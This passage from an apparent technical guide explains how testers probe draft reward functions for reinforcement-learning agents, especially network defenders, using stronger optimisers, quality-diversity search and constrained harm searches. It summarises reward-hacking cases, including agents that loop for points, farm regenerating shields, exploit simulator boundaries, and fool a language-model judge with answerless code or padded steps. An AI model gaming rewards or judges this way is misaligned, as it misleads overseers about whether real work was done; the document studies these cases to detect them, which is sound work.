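Scripts, hand calculations and fuzzing find only the faults someone thought to look for. Reinforcement learning can find others, because it tries huge numbers of action sequences and reinforces those that raise the return. If the draft reward favours a harmful policy, an agent trained on it may learn that policy in the simulator, where it does no damage. The tester therefore trains agents solely for testing, and trains them harder than the agent planned for deployment.

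### The procedure

The tester trains agents on the draft reward with larger neural networks, longer training, more learning algorithms and more random seeds than the planned agent will have. (A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so a new seed repeats the same method with different random numbers.) At regular intervals the tester saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and runs it for many episodes with learning switched off. For each checkpoint, the tester records the proxy return and each part of the independent measure, such as the number of steps with a compromised server. The tester then plots these values together, first against training time and then against the strength of the optimiser.

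Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the main warning sign as a pair of inequalities. With J₁ for the proxy return, J₂ for the true return and πₜ for the policy at stage t of the optimisation, the tester flags any point where

J₁(πₜ₊₁) > J₁(πₜ) and J₂(πₜ₊₁) < J₂(πₜ).

This is the condition for hackability, applied to two policies that training has produced. The independent measure is used as J₂, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better. Both values are averages over a sample of episodes, so small drops can occur by chance. A flag is worth investigating if the drop is larger than the sampling error and recurs with other seeds.

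The rule can miss a flaw if the agent finds the harmful policy so early that no better checkpoint exists to compare it with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a helpful definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy does worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. The paper notes that the definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward to begin with. For a protection agent, the reference could be a script of the human defenders' standard procedure. An agent that earns a higher proxy return than the script but protects the network less well should be flagged, whatever its learning curve looks like.

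The proxy return can also rise while the independent measure stays level. Wahi gives an example from a language-model system for identifying defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations used vocabulary that the automated judge was more likely to pass. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Somebody watching only the pass rate would have thought the system had improved a great deal.

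The tester should look at how the proxy and true returns change as optimisation gets stronger, because a gap between them is not a fault in itself. For example, if the proxy return always equals the true return plus a constant, both rank all policies the same way.

### Nine flawed rewards in four environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the founding experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on a true reward.

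In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it tightens, loosens or maintains social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. None of the four environments has an attacker, but the COVID and glucose agents do protect people's health.

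Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others replaced or omitted a quantity, and one proxy measured the right thing over too small an area. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether any fall came with an abrupt change in behaviour.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
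| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
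| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Stronger optimisation lowered the true reward under five of the nine proxies, and under four of those five the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. Because the researchers chose the faults in the proxies, these results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary draft reward would fail.

The clearest case is the traffic proxy that rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which scored higher because the other traffic didn't slow down. In a hypothetical example, if 20 cars all travel at 28 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 28. If one car stops on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the people in the stopped car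 never get home.

In the COVID environment, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. They kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. The true reward fell because it included the political damage of imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. Some people would call this early restriction good policy. In the glucose environment, the stronger agents reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment was more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues took the point of view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but another patient might prefer the stronger agent. The count of five therefore depends partly on which true reward the researchers chose.

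### Four ways to make an optimiser stronger

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment. As a check, they also varied the length of training in Riverraid, the precision of the agent's actions in the traffic environment, and the accuracy of its observations in the COVID environment.

The Riverraid result shows why a tester should vary more than one of these. The paper's summary of results lists the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight as harmless, and a tester who had tried only bigger networks would have approved it. But when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell as the proxy reward kept rising.

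When the agent could act more precisely in the traffic environment, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell. Testing more of the population in the COVID environment, which gave the agent better observations, had a similar but smaller effect. The rule of flagging a rising proxy return would have missed both, so the tester should also flag cases where the independent measure falls while the proxy return stays level.

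A proxy can be easy to exploit even when it correlates well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 episodes, using one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was positive in every setting they tested except the traffic proxy for average speed, and mostly strong. It was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but still high. A tester who finds that the proxy and the independent measure agree on the behaviour of early agents has therefore learned little about what a well-trained agent will do.

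### Why a clean result from a weak optimiser doesn't carry over

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt changes phase transitions. A simple model shows how they can arise. Suppose an agent can either merge or block the ramp, and that more capable agents do both better, as measured by the proxy. Below some level of capability, merging earns the higher proxy return, so training produces agents that merge. Above that level, blocking earns more. At the crossover the two policies have equal proxy returns, so the proxy curve shows no jump, but the true return drops at once from the value of merging to the value of blocking. Until then, every improvement in capability has raised both scores. (In the actual experiments, the proxy reward often rose sharply at the threshold as well.)

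Extending the trend from weaker agents would therefore predict the wrong result. The difficulty of the harmful behaviour isn't much help in predicting it either. Stopping a car seems to take less skill than merging it, yet it was the larger networks that stopped, and the paper doesn't explain why.

A simple detector of unintended policies also proved unreliable. Pan and colleagues had it judge policies by how far their actions differed from those of one trusted policy, which had a fairly small network. They tried three versions on five tasks, and each version scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 policies per task, but they give no reason to rely on such a detector in place of a strong optimiser.

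The tester should therefore always report a clean result together with the optimiser's network size, training length, algorithms and number of seeds. If the owners later decide to deploy a larger agent or one trained for longer, the tester has to repeat the search.

Later research supports the general pattern, though much of it concerns language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that strong optimisation can turn small imperfections in a proxy into systematic exploitation, and it treats the amount of optimisation as a risk in its own right. The survey goes too far in saying that, in common methods of training language models on human preferences, aggressive optimisation of an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality. A proxy that is wrong only by a constant does no harm however hard anyone optimises it, and four of the nine proxies in the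 2022 experiment caused no fall in true reward as the networks grew.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more exact result for a different kind of optimisation, generating several answers and favouring those with high proxy scores. Under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as this selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls the point where a rise turns into a fall the hacking threshold. Even under these conditions, a curve that is still rising may not have reached its threshold. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself instead of choosing among its outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a tester shouldn't assume that the curve will turn only once.

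Wahi argues that the distance an optimiser moves from the agent's starting behaviour doesn't alone determine the harm. The paper contains mathematical arguments but no new experiments on models. A stronger optimiser can move further, but it may move towards policies that the proxy scores correctly, and a weak optimiser may do serious damage if an exploit lies close to the starting point. It makes sense to run the optimisers that need the least compute first, since they sometimes find a flaw before the others are needed.

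### Flaws that ordinary training has exposed

In several documented cases, researchers found a flaw by training an agent, without looking for one. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many directly from the researchers involved. They chose the accounts because they were interesting, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

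The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players on average and never finished the race.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to hold back from killing these units, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. For example, if a unit has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield, killing it at once earns 150 points of damage, but every time its shield recovers, another 50 become available. This is a flaw in the reward, since the same behaviour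 would score well in a perfect copy of the game.

Agents in the same challenge also exploited a simulator flaw. They ran outside the area where the training software controlled their units, and control passed back to StarCraft's own computer player, which was fairly good at fighting. The researchers saw the reward rising and thought the agents were learning to fight, until they watched them. A count of battles won would probably have risen too, so an independent measure would have had to record what was controlling the units. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

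Dharna and colleagues present this as happening after the researchers had fixed the shield problem. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, says it happened in the first experiments without the extra reward for damage. The case is therefore poor evidence that closing one loophole led the agents to find another.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent case, from a benchmark for language-model agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. A verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as the identity of an email, and uses a language model to judge free text. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit the language-model judge on search tasks, where the only action to check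 is the final message to the user. The agent filled the message with increasingly complex code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. Adding a general check on the message's style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier with correct solutions they had altered in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid. They point out that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But these attempts came from agents doing the benchmark's tasks, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the verifier would stay accurate against an agent trained to satisfy it.

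In network defence, ordinary training was enough to produce the Yawning Titan agents of Bates and colleagues that restored a machine at every step.

### When the optimiser has failed to learn

Harmful high-scoring policies may exist even if the search finds none, because the optimiser may not have learned well enough to find them.

When Knox and colleagues reviewed rewards for self-driving cars, they knew of no research on how trial-and-error design affects the finished reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues then studied this effect in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be free of hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

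The researchers tested 107 rewards with four learning algorithms (Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C) and counted the steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes. All 107 rewards had the right optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts of food and water. One reward led to 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked out this pair because the gap was so large. When they repeated the test 30 times, the averages were closer, at about 139,000 and 15,000, but the difference was still far too big to be chance.

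More generally, how well a reward worked with one algorithm barely predicted how well it would work with another. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the correlation between the rankings of the rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C. A tester who used only A2C could easily approve a harmful reward because A2C had learned nothing from it.

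In a world this small, the tester can avoid the problem by calculating the best policy instead of training an agent to find it. The standard method is value iteration. It starts with a guess V(s) at the highest return available from each state s, and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)],

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The values settle down, and the best policy takes the action with the largest bracket in each state. If that policy behaves badly, the reward is at fault, and no failure of learning can hide it.

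Booth and colleagues used this method to check rewards that 30 people with training in reinforcement learning had written for the same task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the intended behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink for ever, although each value looks reasonable on its own. An agent that does this gets 0.3 at every step, while one that sets out for food may become thirsty on the way and get −1 per step until it returns to the water.

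CAGE 2 has far too many states to solve exactly, but a tester could cut the network down to two or three machines with a scripted attacker and solve that version. This would reveal penalties that are wrongly weighted against each other, but not flaws that need the full network. For the full version, the best available check is to compare the optimiser's proxy return with the highest anyone has obtained by any means. In the one-machine example from the scripted policies, cutting the machine off earned +8.9. An optimiser that ends at −11 has missed a policy with a higher return, so its good behaviour is not evidence that the reward is sound. The agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward scored far below the winning design, so good behaviour from them would not be evidence either.

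Many trained agents may not learn enough to test the top of a reward's range. This was true of 58 of the 67 policies trained on the humanoid robot tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which never got above 75% of the benchmark's reward. Simple scripts exceeded 75% on two of the tasks.

### Choosing the optimisers

Algorithms differ so much in what they can learn that using two or three dissimilar ones is better than using many similar ones. Booth and colleagues found that PPO and A2C gave the most similar results of any pair, so adding DDQN to PPO would probably reveal more than adding A2C. When the researchers varied the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the rankings of 5,196 rewards again had little in common. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best, so the tester should rescore any suspicious policy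 with the settings planned for the real agent.

Running more seeds helps find flaws that training exposes only sometimes. If a fraction p of runs would find a harmful policy, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five runs have a 5% chance of all missing a policy that 45% of runs would find. With 25 runs, there is the same 5% chance of missing a policy that only 11% of runs would find. To find policies that the training method can never reach, the tester needs a different algorithm or starting point.

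The tester should also keep the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run as well as the last one, because a harmful policy might appear halfway through training and then disappear. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared 30 design choices, and keeping the checkpoint with the highest return on its own reward was one of only four that clearly improved results.

The amount of computing needed depends on the task. The networks that Pan and colleagues chose as trustworthy ranged from one layer of four units to two layers of 96. It is reasonable to train networks of several sizes for several lengths of time, with the largest well above what the owners intend to deploy, and to go further if the independent measure is still changing at the top of the range. Emerson and colleagues' fast version of CAGE 2 makes this practical for that task, though any finding from it should be confirmed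 in the original simulator.

The tester must also choose whether to let the searching agent see the simulator's hidden state. An agent that knows which machines the attacker controls has an easier problem and may find high-scoring policies sooner, but it may also find policies that no real defender could carry out. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The agent had access to the network's internal state and learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. If a searcher with hidden information finds a harmful policy, the tester should check whether an agent with ordinary observations can do the same.

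The tester needs runs in which the optimiser can see which machines are compromised and runs in which it can't, because some bad behaviour comes from missing information. A defender that can't tell which machines are compromised may restore all of them as a precaution, whereas one that can tell has no reason to restore the clean ones. The first kind of run can therefore miss this behaviour.

The tester can also train the agent to copy a scripted exploit and then let it continue learning from the reward. If the agent keeps or improves the exploit, the reward supports the harmful behaviour, even if ordinary training would rarely discover it. If the agent switches to a higher-scoring policy, the tester should examine what that policy does. This test shows whether training would preserve a known exploit, but not how likely training is to find one from scratch.

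Finally, the tester should train the agents in varied situations, not only difficult ones. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a method that chose environments for their ability to expose a faulty driving reward did better than one that chose hard environments. One useful case was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward led the self-driving car to crash. For a network defender, the tester would include small networks, quiet episodes and different footholds for the attacker alongside the most severe attacks.

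## Searching for many different high-scoring policies

Once a training run has found one loophole, the agent usually earns more reward by exploiting it better than by looking for another. Runs with new random seeds often find the same loophole, so a second one can stay hidden until somebody closes the first.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, measured this on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. To find weaknesses in the program that controls the goalkeeper, they trained an attacking player to score against it. Twenty runs with different seeds produced only two ways of scoring, a snapshot from the left of the goal (nine runs) and a backhand from the right (eleven runs). The researchers then trained ten agents one after another, and gave each new agent no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had scored with the same type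 of shot from within two metres of the same place. These agents found both original methods and eight more. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, had used a related method that gives the ordinary reward only for sufficiently new behaviour and otherwise rewards exploration.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, show why adding seeds can be so inefficient. In their simplest example, two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They get 4 points each if both choose the stag and 1 each if both choose the hare. If only one chooses the stag, that hunter loses 10 points and the other gets 3. Suppose one hunter chooses the stag with probability θ. The other does better with the stag only if

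4θ − 10(1 − θ) > 3θ + (1 − θ),

which means that θ must be above 11/12. If both hunters start below that value, learning moves both towards the hare. With random starting probabilities this happens in (11/12)², or 84%, of runs, so at most 16% can reach the better outcome. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 points instead of 10, the limit is 2%. A single defender could face a similar obstacle if a harmful policy scores well only when all its parts are in place, for example if isolating a subnet helps only once every machine on it is isolated.

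### Four policies, one of them harmful

An invented example shows what a broader search has to find. Suppose a network defender could learn only four policies, and we measure each policy's harm as the percentage of staff working time lost.

| Policy | Proxy return | Harm | Decoys per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes intruders early | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| B: traps intruders with decoys | 98 | 0 | 12 |
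| C: cuts 40% of staff machines off the network | 97 | 40 | 2 |
| D: reacts late | 60 | 5 | 0 |

Ordinary training with several seeds finds A and B, and a tester who saw only those would approve the reward. Policy D does some harm, but training already tends to avoid it because its return is low. Policy C is the main concern. A's higher score doesn't guarantee that training will produce A instead, because the gap is only three points and a different attacker, a small change to the simulator or an unlucky seed could easily reverse it.

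### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that score well and differ from one another. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a performance measure and a few behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that summarise how a solution behaves. Dividing the range of each descriptor into intervals gives a grid. To test a reward, the tester searches over policies and uses the proxy return as the performance measure:

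1. Create some random policies, run each one in the simulator, and record its return and descriptors.
2. Put each policy in the grid cell that matches its descriptors. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher return.
3. Pick a stored policy at random and make a slightly altered copy.
4. Run the copy. Store it if its cell is empty or if its return is higher than the occupant's.
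5. Repeat the last two steps until the computing budget runs out.

For each cell c, the search looks for the policy π that maximises J₁(π) among those whose descriptors fall in c. The tester then computes the independent measure for every stored policy and checks for cells where the proxy return and the harm are both high.

The tester can also use harm as a descriptor. The grid shows the highest proxy return found at each level of harm. With harm intervals ten points wide, A occupies the lowest cell in the example and C is the only policy in its cell, so the tester can see that losing 40% of staff time lowers the return by only three points. If the number of decoys were the only descriptor, A and C would fall in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would discard C because A scores higher.

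Mouret and Clune point out that a cell may stay empty because its combination of descriptors is impossible or because the search failed to reach it. An empty cell therefore doesn't show that no policy with those descriptors exists.

The grid also grows quickly as descriptors are added. With five intervals per descriptor, three descriptors give 125 cells and ten give almost ten million. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a variant that avoids this by dividing the space into a chosen number of regions. Most of these methods also rely on evolutionary steps such as random alteration, which require more computation as policies grow. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adapts PPO to train a small population of policies, where each policy's reward depends partly on what the others do. On tasks with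 images as input, its policies scored about as well as ordinary PPO policies and were much more diverse. A CAGE 2 defender receives only 52 bits as input, so small policies may be enough and the evolutionary methods are probably practical.

### Diversity among near-optimal policies

MAP-Elites spends much of its effort on cells where every policy scores badly. A second family of methods accepts only policies whose return is close to the best. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train n policies together to

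maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to J₁(πᵢ) ≥ αJ* for every i,

where J* is the best return and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.95, every policy must earn at least 95% of the best return. To compare behaviour, DOMiNO uses a list of features φ(s,a), such as the positions of a robot's joints. The average of these features over everything policy i does is ψᵢ. One of its measures of diversity is

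½ Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²,

which grows as each policy moves away from its nearest neighbour. During training, policy i earns an extra reward of φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ) at each step, where j is that neighbour. If a defender already sets up more decoys than its neighbour, for example, it earns something extra for each further decoy.

The first policy in the set receives only the ordinary reward, and its return is the estimate of J*. For the others, an adjustable weight emphasises the ordinary reward when a policy's return is too low and diversity when it is high enough. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a simulated walker for standing, and DOMiNO found policies that stood on both legs, stood on one leg, spread the legs or stamped. These behaviours are harmless, but they show how much a simple reward can leave undetermined.

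A percentage threshold doesn't work when returns are negative, as they are in CAGE 2. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that the rule assumes a positive best return. If the best return is −16 and α is 0.9, the threshold is −14.4, which no policy can reach.

SMERL, a method from Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, avoids this by setting the slack in points:

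J₁(π) ≥ J* − ε.

SMERL gives each policy a label z and trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the label from the states the policy visits. A policy whose return is within the slack receives a bonus of log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the right label and p is the probability of guessing it by chance. A policy can increase its bonus by visiting states that the others don't. With four equally likely policies, p is 0.25, so if the discriminator assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 1.28 (using natural logarithms).

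Kumar and colleagues estimate J* by training an ordinary agent first. If that agent learns badly, the search will accept mediocre policies. For example, a threshold based on the agents Bates and colleagues trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward would be about 80 points lower than one based on the winning design. The tester should therefore use the highest return anyone has obtained as the estimate of J*.

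DOMiNO and SMERL were built to make agents robust to changes in their surroundings, and the policies they find may differ in ways that don't matter to a tester. In the example, with a slack of 5 points and decoys as the only feature, a set of two policies would consist of A and B, and the tester would still not know about C.

### Training on altered rewards

Tang and colleagues use a third approach, reward randomisation. They alter the reward at random, train a policy on each altered version, and then score the resulting policies with the original reward. They do this because training on an altered reward may easily find a policy that is hard to reach under the original.

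For the two hunters, Tang and colleagues prove that drawing the four payoffs at random N times, and training once on each draw, finds the better outcome with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten draws are enough for a 99% chance. In the version where a lone stag hunter loses 100 points, ordinary training would need at least 230 restarts for the same chance. They also tested the method on the online game Agar.io, where ordinary training always produced the same low-reward strategy. Reward randomisation found several others, some of which gave every player a higher reward.

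To apply this to a network defender, the tester would write the reward as a weighted sum of terms, such as root access, restores and disruptions, and draw new weights at random. In one draw, restores might carry no penalty, and the agent might learn to restore machines constantly. That policy loses a point for every restore under the original CAGE 2 reward, so it matters only if its total reward is still close to the best. Tang and colleagues also continue training their best policy on the original reward. A tester who does this should also keep the earlier policy, because the extra training may remove the harmful behaviour.

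Changing the weights can't reveal much about something the reward leaves out. If no term measures staff time, the tester has to add one to the altered rewards, such as a small bonus for each machine the defender cuts off. The tester is then already searching for a particular harm and may as well do so systematically.

### Searching for harm directly

Let H(π) be the harm a policy does according to the independent measure, and let δ be the slack. The tester looks for the policy that solves

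maximise H(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ J* − δ.

This has the same form as the DOMiNO problem, with harm in place of diversity and the slack in points. A standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the objective and the constraint in a single formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = H(π) + λ(J₁(π) − J* + δ).

The weight λ, which can't be negative, sets how much the proxy return counts. If harm is a sum of amounts h(s,a) over the steps of an episode, then for any fixed λ the tester can train an ordinary agent with the reward h(s,a) + λr(s,a), where r is the proxy reward. After each round of training, the tester updates the weight:

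λ ← max(0, λ − η(J₁(π) − J* + δ)),

where η is a small positive number. If the return is above the threshold, λ falls and harm counts for more. If the return is below it, λ rises. The amount h may depend on the simulator's hidden state even if the agent sees only its usual observations.

In the four-policy example, a slack of 5 puts the threshold at 95. If λ starts at 20, the values of L are 0 + 20 × 5 = 100 for A, 60 for B, 40 + 20 × 2 = 80 for C and 5 − 20 × 35 = −695 for D, so training produces A. Because A's return is above the threshold, λ falls, and once it is below 13.3, C has a higher value than A. C's return is also above the threshold, so λ continues down to zero while C keeps the highest value, and the search finds this policy, which ordinary seeds missed.

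Finding C proves that a harmful policy can score within five points of the best, but not that training on the proxy reward alone would lead to it. To learn more about that, the tester can continue training from C on the proxy reward, as with a scripted exploit.

Nobody seems to have published a run of this search on a protection agent. The closest work is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which trains a language model to earn high scores by exploiting errors in a learned reward. Genuine and exploitative answers can both score highly, so the paper has to train another network to tell them apart. In a network simulator, the tester can compute harm from the full state, which makes the direct search more practical. But that search finds only the kinds of harm the tester has chosen to measure. A diversity search may find others, as long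 as somebody examines the policies it returns.

### Choosing the slack and the descriptors

With a slack of 2, the threshold in the example is 98, and C falls short of it. The search may still reveal C indirectly, because a defender that plays C in two out of three episodes and A in the rest meets the constraint, with an average return of 98 and an average harm of about 27. A tight slack can therefore make a flaw look smaller than it is.

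A very loose slack can make the search return a policy that scores too badly for any competent training run to produce. With a slack of 40, for example, the search would return D instead of C if D did 50 points of harm instead of 5. It makes sense to run the search with several slack values and plot the worst harm found at each. Harm that appears at a small slack is the most worrying. The normal spread in returns between training runs is a reasonable value to start with, because if ordinary seeds differ by five points, training could also produce a harmful policy three points below the best.

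*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to concentrate on the top of the range. It proves that choosing the option with the highest proxy score can cause a large loss if the proxy greatly overrates even one option. Underrated options do little damage as long as the proxy scores at least one good option accurately.

For a network defender, sensible descriptors to start with would be the share of hosts cut off, the number of restores per host and the share of user traffic served. The first separates a defender that protects hosts from one that cuts them off. CAGE 2 has no command for cutting off a host, so the tester could instead use the share of hosts restored at least once.

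Counting the restores on each machine would show whether the defender keeps restoring one clerk's computer. But with five intervals for each of the 13 machines in CAGE 2, this would give more than 1.2 billion cells. Recording only the total and the highest count on any one machine keeps most of the useful information.

User traffic served is the most general of the three descriptors because it falls however the defender causes the disruption. In the hockey study, the software recorded strategies only when the player shot the puck, but some agents surprised the researchers by learning to score without taking a shot. Similarly, a descriptor that counted only isolated hosts would miss a defender that disconnected staff by changing a firewall rule.

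Averages can also mislead. One hockey agent shot from either of two positions, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position. Later agents could therefore still earn reward for some of the same shots. Similarly, a defender that cuts off nobody against B-line and everybody against Meander has an average of 50%, which describes neither case, so the tester should compute the descriptors separately for each attacker.

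### What these searches have found

Most of the published evidence concerns policy weaknesses. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, tested TiZero, a team of agents that had learned simulated football over 45 days of large-scale training. Their method, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to search over starting situations rather than policies. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and looks in each cell for the arrangement of players that gives the highest value of

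V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

Here V(X, Y) is 1 if X scores against Y within a short period of play, −1 if Y scores, and 0 if neither does. The reference policies were 48 earlier checkpoints of TiZero and three of the game's built-in players.

TiZero did slightly better than the references in random situations, but a nominally weaker reference did better in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal when not under pressure, and failed to stop opponents who ran slowly with the ball.

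The reward for goals correctly counts own goals against the team, so the own goals are not evidence of a flaw in that reward. The reference policies often scored from the same positions. TiZero's training used shaping, which might have contributed to some of the mistakes, but MADRID wasn't designed to test for that.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses quality-diversity search to find failures of trained policies, and Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, provide a general tool for testing such policies. Such tests can expose the effects of a reward flaw. In Gross and colleagues' example, a spaceship crashes because its reward puts too much weight on landing fast. To find the cause of a failure like this, the tester can run a better policy from the same starting situation and compare proxy returns. The fault is in the reward or the simulator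 if the crashing policy gets the higher return, and in the agent's policy if the better one does.

The hockey study also found weaknesses in a player, the goalkeeper, rather than in a reward. Six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found, which is good evidence that the search finds things people care about. The longer of its two searches trained 30 agents in 48 hours on a single computer and kept 19 strategies, only three of which came from the last 11 agents. The two searches used different seeds and didn't find exactly the same strategies, so a single search can miss some.

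There is little direct evidence about rewards. In the closest study, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) applied MAP-Elites to neural networks that score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They took correct solutions and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the overall score. Their grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five edit sizes.

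For one of these networks, with the overall score computed as the average over steps, the search found 44 such edits in ten cells. The largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. Padding was the main cause. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

m(u − r) / (k + m).

Four extra steps that score 0.9 each would therefore raise a four-step solution from 0.7 to 0.8 without improving the reasoning. When the reward used the lowest step score instead of the average, the search found only one successful edit, because added steps can't raise the minimum. Averaging is a real flaw in how the reward combines its parts, but because many edits can exploit it, ten filled cells don't necessarily mean ten different flaws.

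With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found successful edits in ten cells, while random search and trying every cell in turn each found them in 12. A search for only the single worst edit found them in three. Looking for variety helped, but on a grid this small a tester can simply try every cell. The edits also came from fixed templates rather than a trained policy, so the study is weak evidence of how well MAP-Elites would work on a network defender.

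Shihab and Afrin also ran MAP-Elites on an artificial grid of 576 cells, where they knew how severe the flaw in each cell was. When the search had covered 96% of the cells, the worst flaw it had missed was 62% as severe as the worst flaw on the grid.

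## Attackers that adapt to the trained defender

The searches described so far vary the defender but not the attacker. The defender's return depends on both, so the searches will miss a fault that only a certain attack triggers unless that attack occurs in the simulator.

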